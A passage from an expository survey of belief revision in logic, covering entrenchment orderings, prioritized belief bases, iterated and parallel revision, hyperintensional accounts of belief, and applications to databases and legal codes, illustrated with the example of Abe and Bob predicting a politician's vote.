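| Minimality | If K is consistent, the sentences outside K are exactly those that rank no higher than any other. |
| Maximality | Only tautologies rank at least as high as every sentence. |

Dominance holds because giving up a sentence requires giving up everything that implies it. Dominance and conjunctiveness together imply that a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched conjunct.

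When a person gives up p, which is not a tautology, she keeps an old belief q if and only if p < p ∨ q. As in Gärdenfors's example of Oscar's hat, p is equivalent to the conjunction of p ∨ q and p ∨ ¬q, so it is exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two. For Abe, that is p ∨ ¬q, so he ranks p ∨ q above p and keeps q. For Bob, it is p ∨ q, so he gives up q. He keeps p ↔ q because p ∨ (p ↔ q) is equivalent to p ∨ ¬q, which he ranks above p.

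An entrenchment ordering differs from the relevance ordering given by Abe's list. On that list p is basic and p ∨ q is derived, so p is more relevant even though it implies p ∨ q. Dominance does not allow p to be more entrenched than p ∨ q. Relevance measures how much a sentence matters in its own right, while entrenchment measures how hard it is to remove, which also depends on what implies it.

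Nebel nevertheless showed that entrenchment is a special case of relevance. If we restrict an entrenchment ordering to the sentences in K and use it as a relevance ordering, we get the same revisions. Any relevance ordering that satisfies dominance and conjunctiveness gives a revision that meets all eight postulates, so the other special conditions on entrenchment don't matter for this result.

An entrenchment ordering is harder to specify than a prioritized base, which needs only a level for each listed sentence. Gärdenfors and Makinson suggested specifying entrenchment by ranking the disjunctions that follow from the beliefs and mention every atom. Nebel doesn't find this very natural, and the number of such disjunctions can grow exponentially with the size of the base.

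### One sentence per level

An easier way to satisfy all eight postulates is to put a single sentence at each level of a prioritized base, which Nebel proved is sufficient. The person goes through the sentences from highest to lowest priority and keeps each one that is consistent with the news combined with the sentences already kept. She never has to choose between sentences of equal priority, so she always arrives at exactly one remainder of her base.

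Suppose the host ranks the four messages in the order given, with "Ann is coming" first. If she learns that not all four guests are coming, she keeps "Ann" and "Bea and Carl" and drops the two messages that mention Dan. If she learns instead that Ann and Carl are not both coming, she keeps "Ann", drops "Bea and Carl" and keeps the other two, so she expects Ann, Bea and Dan. These responses satisfy Subexpansion, which does not constrain them because the stronger report contradicts what she believed after the weaker one.

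In 1989 Nebel concluded that, judged by the postulates, choosing one remainder of a base is "more rational" than combining all of them. It also doesn't force a person to form an opinion about everything, as choosing one remainder of a belief set does.

The postulates test only whether a person's choices are consistent with each other. Suppose someone with the base {a, b} learns ¬a ∨ ¬b, and the method makes her conclude either that only a is true or that only b is. If she trusts one source more than the other, that is the right response. If she ranked the sentences only because the method needs a ranking, she has no evidence for her conclusion, and it violates Dalal's principle of fairness. In that case, combining the remainders is better, even though it can violate Subexpansion.

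### Recognizing a base from the outside

So far we have derived preferences from a base. Hansson asked the reverse question of whether we can tell, only from how a belief set changes, that there is a base behind it. A contraction on K is *base-generated* if K has a base such that, for every p, K ÷ p is the closure of what remains when we contract that base by p. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a contraction on a consistent belief set comes from partial meet contraction of a finite base if and only if it satisfies eight conditions. Five are the AGM postulates for contraction except recovery (closure, success, inclusion, vacuity and extensionality), and the other three are new.

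| Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Finitude | There is a finite set X such that every K ÷ p is the closure of some subset of X. |
| Symmetry | If the contracted sets K ÷ r that imply p are exactly those that imply q, then K ÷ p = K ÷ q. |
| Conservativity | If K ÷ q is not included in K ÷ p, then some K ÷ r includes K ÷ p and does not imply p, but would imply it together with K ÷ q. |

Finitude reflects the fact that a finite base can shrink in only finitely many ways. Symmetry is the counterpart for belief sets of uniformity for bases. Conservativity resembles Hansson's relevance postulate. It requires that if a person loses something by giving up p that she would have kept on giving up q, then what she would have kept must be able to help imply p.

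None of these conditions refers to a base. When there are finitely many atoms, every AGM contraction of a consistent belief set satisfies them, because we can use a base that contains one sentence from each class of equivalent beliefs. The other contractions that satisfy Hansson's conditions violate recovery, such as the reader's response when she learns that her book about Cleopatra is a novel.

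Falakh and colleagues take a different approach. They let ∗ be a function of the written knowledge base and the news, and weaken R4 so that it covers only the news:

If α ≡ β, then φ ∗ α ≡ φ ∗ β.

This part of R4 follows from other postulates. If α and β are equivalent and consistent, φ ∗ α implies β, so adding β to it changes nothing. R5 and R6 then make φ ∗ α equivalent to φ ∗ (α ∧ β). By the same argument, φ ∗ β is equivalent to φ ∗ (α ∧ β), so φ ∗ α and φ ∗ β are equivalent.

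Without the full R4, Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem still holds in an adjusted form. Each knowledge base has an ordering of the models that puts its own models first, but equivalent knowledge bases can have different orderings. A single revision function can then give Abe and Bob different answers, because they supply different knowledge bases. Both of their orderings fit this theory, as does every base with one sentence per level. The host's unranked messages don't fit it, because Falakh and colleagues keep R6 and require every ordering to rank any two models against each other.

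### Do preferences explain the difference?

Saying that Bob's selection function prefers Cn({p ↔ q}) to Cn({q}) does little to explain why he expects Ms. Smith to vote against the subsidy. That only repeats that he keeps p ↔ q and gives up q. The same is true of an ordering of models or an entrenchment ordering if we work it out from his responses.

A base seems to do better because a short list determines many responses at once. Take K = Cn({p, q}) with two atoms. There are 189 ways to revise K that satisfy the six basic postulates, and 13 of them also satisfy the two supplementary ones. The list {p, q} determines one of them. If we know that Abe listed these two sentences for some reason other than to fit his revisions, we can predict his responses to ¬p, to ¬q and to ¬p ∨ ¬q, and those predictions could turn out to be false.

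The prediction is useful only if we have that independent reason, because if we may choose the sentences after seeing how a person responds, we can use Lewis's construction to find a list for any of the thirteen. Lewis says that there is formally "nothing to choose" between premises and orderings. For him the question is whether the premises we would naturally select also lump and divide information in the right way, and he offers no opinion. Nebel holds that base revision gives the right results only when the list reflects how relevant the sentences are. He prefers to state the relevance ordering explicitly, so that nobody confuses it with the way someone happened to write the beliefs down.

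A defender of AGM can reply that logic isn't meant to settle whether Abe should trust Ms. Smith. It is meant to determine which patterns of revision are coherent, and Abe can choose among them using what he knows about his sources. This is a fair reply, but it makes the original answer to the puzzle less satisfying. If Abe has a reason to trust Ms. Smith, the two men's full beliefs differ after all. If he has none, his preference describes what he will do but does not justify it.

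The list does have one practical advantage over a selection function. After Abe revises his base, he has a new list from which we can read off new preferences, but a selection function for K doesn't apply to the belief set that replaces K.

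## Repeated revision and the form of new information

Suppose Abe has learned that the party will oppose the subsidy (¬p) and still expects Ms. Smith to vote for it (q). He then learns that she and the party will end up on the same side (p ↔ q). This contradicts his revised beliefs, so he has to give up ¬p or q. His old selection function doesn't apply to his new belief set, Cn({¬p, q}).

The AGM postulates place few constraints on such sequences. Delgrande and Jin (2012), in *Parallel Belief Revision*, cite the result that if β is compatible with the beliefs held after learning α, then learning α and then β has the same effect as learning α ∧ β. If β contradicts those beliefs, as in Abe's case, the postulates don't connect the second response with the first.

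### What a revised base supplies

With a belief base, Abe can revise again immediately. His base is now {q, ¬p}, whose remainders with respect to ¬(p ↔ q) are {q} and {¬p}. Combined with the new information p ↔ q, the first implies that p and q are both true and the second that both are false, so simple base revision leaves him believing only p ↔ q. In the early 1990s, Hansson thought the most important advantage of belief bases was that they could account for repeated changes, which theories of belief sets could not yet do satisfactorily.

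Ties between remainders reduce the advantage. Hansson's partial meet contraction needs a selection function for every base a person might reach. Simple base revision needs none, but it produces a set of consequences instead of a new list, so someone has to write the list. Nebel joins the remainders with "or". Suppose the base is {a, b, c} and the new information is that a and b are not both true. The remainders are {a, c} and {b, c}, so the new base contains (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c) and the new information. If c then turns out to be false, the person has to give up the disjunction. She also loses the belief that at least one of a and b is true, although c is unrelated to it. If she had written the same content as two sentences, c and a ∨ b, she would have kept the second. After each tie, the division into sentences matters again, but it no longer reflects the person's sources.

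Nebel notes that with one sentence at each priority level, the base "simply shrinks" instead of filling up with disjunctions. The Reasoning Utility Package, a program from 1982, worked this way. But then each new sentence needs a place in the ranking. If Abe ranks ¬p above q, he concludes that Ms. Smith opposes the subsidy too, and if he ranks it below q, he concludes that the party supports the subsidy after all. His original list doesn't determine which ranking to use. In 1989 Nebel left repeated contraction aside because it requires a rule for updating the preferences. In *Bringing Belief Base Change into Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2019), Souza and Moreira take up this problem for prioritized bases. They report that some well-known postulates for repeated revision correspond to ways of transforming the priorities, but others may not.

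### From belief sets to epistemic states

Abe's preferences can also change while his belief set stays the same. Before the party changes its position, a colleague might tell him that Ms. Smith always votes with her party (p ↔ q), which he already believes.

Darwiche and Pearl's rule C2, under which later news cancels any earlier news it contradicts, creates a sharper form of the problem. Suppose one reasoner believes ¬p and q, and another believes ¬p and ¬q. Both learn p ∧ q, which gives them the same belief set, Cn({p, q}). Both then learn ¬p. Under C2, each must respond as if she had heard only ¬p, which she believed at the start, so the first again believes q and the second ¬q. But their beliefs were equivalent when they learned ¬p, so Katsuno and Mendelzon's R4 requires them to agree, and no operator can satisfy both rules.

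In 1997 Darwiche and Pearl resolved the conflict by applying revision to epistemic states, which include both the belief set and the preferences that guide revision. If Ψ denotes an epistemic state, R4 changes as follows.

| Version | Condition |
|---|---|
| Katsuno and Mendelzon | If φ₁ ≡ φ₂ and α ≡ β, then φ₁ ∗ α ≡ φ₂ ∗ β. |
| Darwiche and Pearl | If Ψ₁ = Ψ₂ and α ≡ β, then Ψ₁ ∗ α ≡ Ψ₂ ∗ β. |

The first version applies to people with equivalent beliefs, while the second applies only to people in identical states. The two reasoners above have the same beliefs after learning p ∧ q, but their states can differ, so they may respond differently to ¬p. Abe and Bob may also respond differently.

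Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, point out that Darwiche and Pearl never defined a state or said when two states are identical. They prefer a version of the postulate that mentions only one state: if α ≡ β, then Ψ ∗ α ≡ Ψ ∗ β. They consider this a faithful reading of AGM, not a weakening of it.

If the notion of a state is so vague that we may attribute any difference in response to a difference in state, the new R4 rules out nothing. The usual remedy is to identify a state with an ordering of the models. No sentences then need to be stored, and a model-based theorist can accept that Abe and Bob respond differently while denying that their sentences are the reason. But Dalal's principle no longer holds in its original form. Dalal's operator fails C2 because it depends only on the models of the old beliefs. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for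 Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis 2019) places it in a class of operators that violate Darwiche and Pearl's postulates. The paper also shows that the postulates allow more ways of revising than orderings of models can capture, so even an ordering may leave out part of a person's state.

### How the ordering changes

Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates correspond to four conditions on the ordering.

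| Postulate | Condition on beliefs | Condition on the ordering |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If β implies α, learning α and then β gives the same beliefs as learning β. | The models of α keep their order among themselves. |
| C2 | If β implies ¬α, learning α and then β gives the same beliefs as learning β. | The models of ¬α keep their order among themselves. |
| C3 | If learning β would make her believe α, it still does after she learns α. | A model of α that is ahead of a model of ¬α stays ahead. |
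| C4 | If learning β would not make her believe ¬α, it still does not after she learns α. | A model of α that is at least level with a model of ¬α stays at least level. |

Jin and Thielscher show that, of the four postulates, only C2 would stop a reasoner from discarding all her old beliefs whenever new information contradicts them.

The conditions still leave a good deal open, as an example from Darwiche and Pearl shows. You see a strange animal and take it for a bird. It comes closer, and you see that it is red. An expert then tells you that it is not a bird. You should still believe that it is red, because whether it is a bird has nothing to do with its color. But the postulates permit *natural revision*, which moves only the most plausible models of the new information to the front and keeps the order of the rest. Seeing the color then moves only the model with a red bird to the front.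 The two models without a bird, one red and one not, remain equally plausible, so when the expert rules out birds you no longer have a view about the color.

Jin and Thielscher therefore add a postulate of *independence*. If a model in which the news is true was at least as plausible as a model in which it is false, the first must become strictly more plausible than the second. The red non-bird then becomes more plausible than the non-red one, and you keep your belief about the color. A stronger rule, *lexicographic revision*, makes every model in which the news is true more plausible than every model in which it is false. Jin and Thielscher reject this rule as too strict, though it suits a reasoner who has full confidence in the latest news.

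### Learning a conjunction and learning its parts

With independence, refuting one of two successive reports no longer forces you to give up the other. It still does if the reports arrive together, because the standard theory can only represent them as one sentence. In an example from Delgrande and Jin, you have no idea whether Alice (a) or Bob (b) went to a party, and a reliable source tells you that both did. You later learn that Alice was not there. If you know of no connection between the two, you should still believe that Bob was. But C2 requires you to drop this belief, since ¬a contradicts a ∧ b and you would not have believed b on hearing ¬a alone. Similarly, if you add a trillion unrelated facts to an empty knowledge base as one conjunction, you lose all of them as soon as one proves false.

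Delgrande and Jin's solution is to let a person revise by a *set* of sentences. Revising by {a ∧ b} and by {a, b} produces the same beliefs at first but different states. In the table, "<" means "ahead of" and braces enclose equally ranked models.

| Step | The news is {a ∧ b} | The news is {a, b} |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | {both, only a, only b, neither} | {both, only a, only b, neither} |
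| After the news | both < {only a, only b, neither} | both < {only a, only b} < neither |
| After ¬a | {only b, neither} < both < only a | only b < the rest |
| Belief about b | none | b is true |

In the first column, C2 keeps the three models of ¬(a ∧ b) level, as they were at the start. In the second, a model in which one of the reported sentences is true moves ahead of the model in which neither is. Delgrande and Jin's postulates also allow "only a" and "only b" to differ in rank after the news, but both must stay ahead of "neither", so b survives in every case. Their two basic postulates are:

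- If a person learns the set S and then learns that some members of S are false, she keeps the other members, provided that this is consistent.
- If she learns some members of S together with the negations of the rest, she ends up with the same beliefs whether or not she learned S beforehand.

They also give a concrete method using Spohn's ranking functions. The best models in which all of S is true get the number zero. The method then works through the other subsets of S, from largest to smallest. For each subset, the best models in which exactly its members are true get a number at least one higher than that of any subset with one more member, and higher still if they were already further behind. Every other model keeps the same distance from the best model in its group. If all four models of the party start at zero, learning {a, b} gives them the numbers 0, 1, 1 and 2.

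The way a reporter divides information into sentences can now express a preference. Someone who learns {a, a ∧ b} and then hears that a and b are not both true keeps a and gives up b. Someone who learns {a, a ∨ b} and then hears ¬a comes to believe b, as in the example of the two hamburger restaurants. Later revision can recover useful beliefs even after someone learns an inconsistent set. A person who learns {a, ¬a, b} has an inconsistent belief set, but if she then learns a, her beliefs are consistent again and include b.

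Delgrande and Jin don't conclude that C2 is wrong. Critics of C2 use a similar example from Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez, in which we learn that a circuit's adder and multiplier both work and then that the adder doesn't. Delgrande and Jin think the example seems to refute C2 only because readers treat the two facts as separate pieces of information. If the facts form a single piece, it is reasonable to give up all of it. Delgrande and Jin reject a generalization of C2 that Dongmo Zhang proposed in 2004, under which a person drops the whole earlier set if the later one conflicts with any part of it.

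### Connected facts

The first of the two basic postulates is too strong. *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* (Chandler and Booth, 2025) changes the circuit example so that we are already convinced that the adder works exactly when the multiplier does. We then learn that both work, and later that the multiplier doesn't. We should now conclude that the adder is broken too, or at least stop believing that it works. But "the adder works and the multiplier doesn't" is logically consistent, so the postulate requires us to keep believing that the adder works. Delgrande and Jin had said informally that b need not survive if Alice and Bob are a couple, but the postulate makes no exception for such cases.

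Their further postulate of *evidence retainment* handles the case better. It protects a member of the earlier set only if the later news, combined with any compatible members of that set, would not have led the person, in her original state, to believe its negation. Someone convinced of the connection would have concluded from "the multiplier is broken" that the adder is broken, so the postulate doesn't protect the claim that the adder works.

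Chandler and Booth also build the new ordering in a different way, without numbers:

1. Revise the old ordering separately by each sentence in the set.
2. Merge the results. All the models that come first in any of these orderings share first place in the new one. Remove them from every ordering and repeat with the models that remain.
3. Revise the merged ordering by the conjunction of the whole set.

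For the party, revising by a gives {both, only a} < {only b, neither}, and revising by b gives {both, only b} < {only a, neither}. Merging these orderings ranks "both", "only a" and "only b" equally, with "neither" last. The person doesn't yet believe the news, so the third step moves "both" to the front, which gives the ordering in the right-hand column of the table.

For the connected circuit, the starting order is {both, neither} < {only the adder, only the multiplier}. With natural revision in every step, the method gives both < neither < {only the adder, only the multiplier}, and a person who learns that the multiplier is broken concludes that neither part works. With lexicographic revision, the model with only the adder working moves ahead of "neither" in the first step and stays ahead after the merger, so the person keeps believing that the adder works. Chandler and Booth's method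 can therefore give the sensible answer but doesn't guarantee it, because a rule for single sentences that gives the latest news too much weight can override what the person knew about the connection.

### Dividing the news and dividing the base

Revision by sets of sentences can explain the difference between Abe and Bob by what each man learned. Suppose both started with no views, Abe learned {p, q}, and Bob learned {p, p ↔ q}. By Delgrande and Jin's method, Abe's ordering is both < {only p, only q} < neither, and Bob's is both < {only p, neither} < only q. When they learn ¬p, Abe believes q and Bob believes ¬q. Before that, they had the same belief set but were in different states, so the result doesn't violate Darwiche and Pearl's R4, which applies only to identical states. We got the same orderings earlier by counting the false sentences in each man's base.

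Dividing new information into separate items is easier to justify than dividing a base into separate sentences. A person who hears two reports can usually tell them apart, whereas the way a base is split into sentences may reflect its author's convenience. The set {a, a ∧ b} looks odd as a list of basic beliefs but natural as a record of reports from two witnesses, one who saw Alice and one who saw both guests. If the guests were not both there, the first witness may still be right, so it makes sense to keep a.

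Delgrande and Jin, however, do not rely on separate sources. In the party example, a single source reports on both guests, and they treat the report as two items because the guests' attendance is unconnected. They concede that if one informant vouched for both parts of the circuit and we find the adder broken, we might plausibly distrust everything the informant told us. Whether two claims share a source is a separate question from whether the facts they describe are connected, and a choice between {a, b} and {a ∧ b} can't express the answers to both. For example, two engineers might each inspect one part of a circuit whose parts are known to fail together. If the adder turns out to be broken, we have to weigh the word of the engineer who inspected the multiplier against the connection between the parts. That depends on how reliable the engineer is and how strong the connection is, and neither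 {a, b} nor {a ∧ b} includes this information.

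## Treating logically equivalent beliefs as different beliefs

Theories that appeal to preferences or epistemic states allow Abe and Bob to have the same beliefs but respond differently. We could instead deny that they have the same beliefs, on the grounds that logically equivalent sentences can express different beliefs. This requires the contents of beliefs to be finer-grained than sets of models.

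A distinction between contents is *hyperintensional* if it separates sentences that are true in exactly the same possible worlds. In an example from *Simple Hyperintensional Belief Revision* (Berto 2018), you spot a furry animal and come to believe that there is a woodchuck behind your house. "Groundhog" is another name for the same animal, but if you don't know that, you needn't believe that there is a groundhog behind your house. The same can happen when logic alone makes two sentences equivalent. "It is raining" is equivalent to "it is raining, and barium either is or isn't a metal", but a child who has never heard of barium can believe the first sentence without believing the second.

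Separating Abe's beliefs from Bob's by denying that Bob believes q requires giving up at least one of two principles. The first is that people believe a conjunction exactly when they believe both conjuncts. The second is that anyone who believes a sentence also believes every sentence equivalent to it. Bob believes p and p ↔ q, so by the first principle he believes p ∧ (p ↔ q). This is equivalent to p ∧ q, so by both principles he believes q, just as Abe does. Together, the principles also imply that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, because if p implies q, then p is equivalent to p ∧ q.

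### What a belief is about

Berto keeps the rule for conjunctions and restricts the rule for equivalent sentences. Every atom has a topic, and the topic of a longer sentence combines the topics of its atoms. Words like "not", "and" and "or" add nothing, so "Jane is not a lawyer" has the same topic as "Jane is a lawyer". Possible worlds are ranked by plausibility, as in AGM. After learning α, a person believes β if and only if:

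1. β is true in all the most plausible worlds in which α is true, and
2. the topic of β is part of the topic of α.

If you learn that Mike is in New Zealand, you come to believe that he is in Oceania. You needn't believe that he is either in Oceania or on the planet Kepler-442b, although this follows logically, because you may never have heard of the planet.

Closure therefore fails, and so does Extensionality, since equivalent reports can have different topics. Success still holds. Contradictory news no longer makes a person believe everything, because "snow is white and not white" is about snow and not about grass. But Berto acknowledges that some of the problem remains, since someone who learns p ∧ ¬p ∧ q must also believe ¬q. A natural counterpart of Superexpansion also fails, but the matching counterpart of Subexpansion holds.

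Logically equivalent sentences with the same atoms also have the same topic, so reordering conjuncts or adding a double negation doesn't change the revision. Nebel's identity criterion also holds. In Berto's example, learning that Mike is unmarried and learning that he is a bachelor lead you to the same beliefs, because either report would make you believe the other.

This theory doesn't work well for Abe's case. When he learns that the party will oppose the subsidy, he can form beliefs only about the topic of what he has learned. If Ms. Smith's vote is a separate topic, he no longer has a view about it, and neither does Bob. Berto notes that the theory doesn't track how new beliefs connect with earlier ones, and that a dynamic version might do so.

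Özgün and Berto give such a version in *Dynamic Hyperintensional Belief Revision*. A person's whole belief state has a topic, which covers everything she has grasped so far. After learning α, she can believe any claim that is true in the most plausible α-worlds and whose topic lies within her old topics and the topic of α combined. She believes all the consequences of her beliefs that fall within the topics she has grasped, but not every logical truth. Logically equivalent reports can lead her to different beliefs only if one of them would introduce her to a topic that the other would not.

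Abe and Bob have both grasped the topics of the party's position and Ms. Smith's vote. Both therefore believe p, q and p ↔ q, so on this theory they have the same beliefs. They can still respond differently to ¬p if they rank the possible worlds differently, but AGM already allowed that.

If Abe and Bob share a ranking, topics can't explain their disagreement. The topic condition can stop a person from forming a belief, but it can't make Abe believe q and Bob believe ¬q, since these can't both be true in the same most plausible worlds. The same limit applies to Berto's example of a *framing effect*, in which the way someone presents information changes the response. A person who hears that she has a one-in-three chance of making a short list believes that she should apply, but she doesn't form this belief if she hears that she has a two-in-three chance of failing. A difference in topic can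 explain why she doesn't conclude that she should apply, but not why she would conclude that she should *not*.

Neither version distinguishes {a, b} from {a ∧ b}, because in both a person believes a conjunction exactly when they believe its conjuncts. Berto defends this rule on the grounds that believing a ∧ b means representing a situation in which both are true, and so does believing a and b together. He grants that a computer might take longer to prove a ∧ b than b ∧ a, but doesn't count this as a difference in what someone believes. To explain why the two bases call for different revisions, we would still need to keep the beliefs as a list.

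### Beliefs drawn from pieces of information

Bozdag (2022), in *A Semantics for Hyperintensional Belief Revision Based on Information Bases*, starts from the information a person holds, which may be incomplete or contradictory and which she needn't believe. A piece of information, or *situation*, makes some atoms true and some false. It may leave others open or make the same atom both true and false. Smaller pieces can be parts of larger ones. We find a person's beliefs in three steps:

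1. Form the largest groups of her pieces of information that are consistent with each other.
2. Select the groups she most prefers.
3. She believes a sentence if each selected group has a piece that makes it true.

In Bozdag's example, an investigator of a library theft has information that there are only two keys and that the butler has one. She also has some information that the maid has the other key and the gardener has none, and some that the reverse is true. If she prefers neither, she believes that the butler has one key and that exactly one of the maid and the gardener has the other.

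To revise by α, she adds a smallest piece that makes α true and then prefers groups that contain such a piece to groups that don't. If there are several smallest pieces, there can be several acceptable results.

Closure and Extensionality fail here too. Success fails because a person's beliefs are always consistent, so she never comes to believe a contradiction, even if someone tells her one. A postulate closely related to Subexpansion also fails, as it did for simple base revision.

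The rule for conjunctions also fails in one direction, because someone who gets a from one piece and b from another might not believe a ∧ b if no single piece contains both. Someone who believes a ∧ b still believes a and b. Unlike in Berto's theory, anyone who believes a also believes a ∨ b, whatever b is about. Reordering a conjunction still makes no difference, and ¬(a ∨ b) remains equivalent to ¬a ∧ ¬b. But learning p ∨ ¬p can have a different effect from learning q ∨ ¬q, because a piece that settles p may contain other information.

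Bozdag's theory distinguishes {a, b} from {a ∧ b}. In one example, two collections of information both make p and q true but have different parts. After learning ¬p, a person with one collection keeps q, while a person with the other loses both. We can read this as the difference between receiving a and b separately and receiving them as one piece. Bozdag's reason for the distinction is that people sometimes accept or reject information together with what came alongside it, as when a reader rejects a reasonable claim because it appeared in a newspaper she distrusts.

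Abe and Bob are harder to represent. Abe's pieces can be p and q, and he keeps q when he learns ¬p. Bob needs a piece that makes p ↔ q true without settling either atom. But if p ↔ q is written as the disjunction "both are true or neither is", a piece makes it true only by making one of the disjuncts true. Bob's piece would therefore have to contain both p and q. This conflicts with ¬p, so he would end up with no view about the vote instead of expecting Ms. Smith to vote against the subsidy.

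Bozdag's conditional offers a way around this. "If p, then q" holds at a piece if every larger piece that extends it and makes p true also makes q true. We can build a model for Bob in which every piece that makes ¬p true also makes ¬q true. When he learns ¬p, he comes to believe ¬q. But he gets the right answer because we have restricted the information he could receive, whereas in the original story he worked it out from something he already believed.

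### Contents as truthmakers

The philosopher Kit Fine's *truthmaker semantics* identifies the content of a sentence with the set of states that make it true. A state is usually only part of a world, such as Ann's being at the party. The truthmakers of a disjunction are those of either disjunct, and a truthmaker of a conjunction combines a truthmaker of each conjunct. Jago explains in *Truthmaker Semantics in Linguistics* that these contents are fine enough to distinguish classically equivalent propositions. "Ann is at the party" has one truthmaker. "Ann is at the party, or Ann and Bea are" has two, although it is true in the same worlds.

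The difference between logically equivalent beliefs can matter even to a perfect reasoner. Suppose she believes that no domino in an infinite row has fallen. If she learned that a particular domino had fallen, she would conclude that all the later ones had fallen too and that the earlier ones were still standing. The world in which the row fell from domino 3 onward must therefore rank ahead of the one in which it fell from domino 2 onward, because domino 3 has fallen in both and she would choose the first on learning that it had fallen. By the same reasoning, each starting point ranks behind the next one. If she now learns only that at least one domino has fallen, no world is best, and she has nothing consistent to believe under a theory that selects the best-ranked worlds. Fine has used a case of this kind to argue that counterfactuals distinguish between logically equivalent suppositions.

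Truthmakers offer a solution. For each state that would make the news true, we find the worlds she would move to if she learned that the state held. From all these worlds, we keep the most plausible. The fall of domino 1 gives one world, the fall of domino 2 gives another, and so on. If these worlds are equally plausible, she believes that the row fell from some point onward and leaves open where the fall started.

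Extensionality fails as a result. If she hears "Domino 3 has fallen", she comes to believe that domino 2 is standing. If she instead hears the equivalent "Domino 3 has fallen, or dominoes 2 and 3 have", she leaves open whether domino 2 has fallen, because this report has an extra truthmaker. She also learns from the longer report what might be the case. With suitable conditions on the worlds she can move to, the other basic postulates and Superexpansion still hold, but Subexpansion does not.

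This kind of revision distinguishes between equivalent *reports*, but it represents the old beliefs as a set of worlds. Abe and Bob therefore start with the same set and must respond alike if they share rules for moving between worlds.

We could represent their old beliefs by truthmakers too. The only truthmaker of Abe's p ∧ q is the state in which both p and q are true. We get the truthmakers of Bob's p ∧ (p ↔ q) by combining p with each way of making p ↔ q true. This gives Abe's state and an impossible one, in which p is both true and false and q is false. If we discard impossible states, the two contents are the same. If we keep them, the contents differ, but we still need a rule that takes Bob from an impossible state to the belief that Ms. Smith will vote against the subsidy. The bases {a, b} and {a ∧ b} have the same content even if we keep impossible states, since combining a truthmaker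 of a with one of b gives a truthmaker of a ∧ b.

Using truthmakers can also lead to distinctions that seem too fine. The report ¬a ∨ ¬b has the truthmakers ¬a and ¬b. If we join the report to itself with "and", we can combine these truthmakers into a third, in which a and b are both false. Someone who believed a and b could then conclude from the original report that exactly one of them is true, but from the report joined to itself only that they are not both true. We can avoid this by always counting combinations of a sentence's truthmakers as truthmakers of that sentence.

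### Contraction with weaker logics

Bozdag leaves contraction for future work, but others have studied it. Souza and Wassermann treat contraction in non-classical logics as hyperintensional change in *Belief Contraction in Non-classical logics as Hyperintensional Belief Change* (2021). Their *Hyperintensional Partial Meet Contractions* (2022) defines hyperintensional contraction for both belief bases and belief sets, and gives postulates that characterize the constructions. In *Contração Seletiva* (2023), Souza uses impossible worlds, in which the laws of logic can fail, and finds strong connections with established operations. Berto avoids impossible worlds to keep classical logic.

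A person's beliefs can also be closed under some logical rules but not others. *Postulates Here, Postulates Everywhere*, a 2026 survey by Rocha and Wassermann, describes operations that use such a weaker closure. These operations depend on syntax less than operations on belief bases do, but more than operations on belief sets do. Suppose a person can only join beliefs with "and" and split conjunctions. The bases {a, b} and {a ∧ b} then both become {a, b, a ∧ b}, apart from repetitions, so a person revises either one in the same way. Bob gains p ∧ (p ↔ q) but not q, because q isn't one of its conjuncts. After revising by ¬p, Abe can still keep q and Bob can keep p ↔ q.

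This would suit someone who agrees with Dalal that "and" shouldn't matter but thinks Abe and Bob should respond differently. Someone who thinks a single witness's testimony should be accepted or rejected as a whole would object. The closure must not allow a sentence to be replaced with an equivalent one, since p ∧ (p ↔ q) is equivalent to p ∧ q.

### Content or reasons

Hector Levesque objected to treating beliefs as mere sentences because it allows someone to believe "a or b" without believing "b or a". Berto agrees that these are the same belief, and the two sentences have the same topic. But topics raise a similar worry, since logics that limit people's beliefs to sentences they are aware of have been criticized for mixing syntax with meaning. Özgün and Berto reply that topics are not linguistic and that different sentences can have the same one. This answers the criticism as far as wording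 goes, but vocabulary still matters because a sentence gets its topic from its atoms. If we replace q with the atom r, "Ms. Smith will vote with her party", we have to decide whether r has the same topic as p and q together.

Another objection is that AGM was never meant to describe people who miss consequences of their beliefs. In Levi's sense, a child who believes that it is raining is also committed to the longer sentence about barium. Berto replies that this leaves us without a logic of belief for real people. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different subjects, but neither helps with Abe and Bob, whose disagreement doesn't depend on a missed consequence or an unfamiliar topic. Even if Bob works out that Ms. Smith will vote for the subsidy and understands everything that Abe does, he should still change his mind about her vote when the party changes its position.

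People can also have different reasons for a belief with exactly the same content. In the device example, describing the content of "the output is 5 volts" more finely won't show whether someone measured the voltage or inferred it. Bozdag's theory can record part of this difference because, much like a belief base, it keeps track of the pieces in which information arrived, and the measurement can be a separate piece.

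## Databases, ontologies and the cost of computing a revision

Much of the information in computer systems is already stored in separate pieces. A database has entries and rules, a legal code has numbered provisions, and a medical vocabulary has definitions. The people who maintain them add, check and remove these pieces one at a time, so the division into sentences matters whether or not it has any bearing on belief.

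### Databases and legal codes

A database contains *facts* about particular items and *integrity rules* that the facts must satisfy. Suppose a company's database records that Ann is in sales, and has the rules that everyone in sales works in Paris and that nobody works in two cities. Ann then turns out to work in London. Simple base revision leaves open which of the three sentences is wrong. If rules rank above facts, as Fagin, Ullman and Vardi proposed, the revision keeps both rules and removes the entry that Ann is in sales.

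This ranking applies to the sentences as the designer entered them. The closure of the database also contains "Ann is in sales and nobody works in two cities", which combines a fact with a rule and has no obvious priority.

Some systems can take their priorities from records they already keep. Nebel cites work by Dov Gabbay and colleagues on logic programming in which each clause is stored with its time of entry and later clauses outrank earlier ones, so each priority level contains a single clause.

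Lawmakers face a similar problem when they *derogate* a norm (remove it from a code). Often several provisions together imply the norm, though none states it. Suppose a town's rules say that residents may join the library and that library members may use the reading room. If the council no longer wants residents to use the reading room, it has to change one of the two provisions, and logic doesn't determine which.

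Alchourrón and Makinson, who had worked on this problem before AGM, proposed a method called *safe contraction* in 1985. It ranks the sentences, finds every smallest set that implies the unwanted one and removes the lowest-ranked member of each. Nebel compares the corresponding revision with prioritized base revision in an abstract example, which we can read as a small legal code:

1. The constitution says that in an emergency the courts stay open.
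2. A statute says that in an emergency the courts and the schools close.
3. A city ordinance says that in an emergency the schools stay open.

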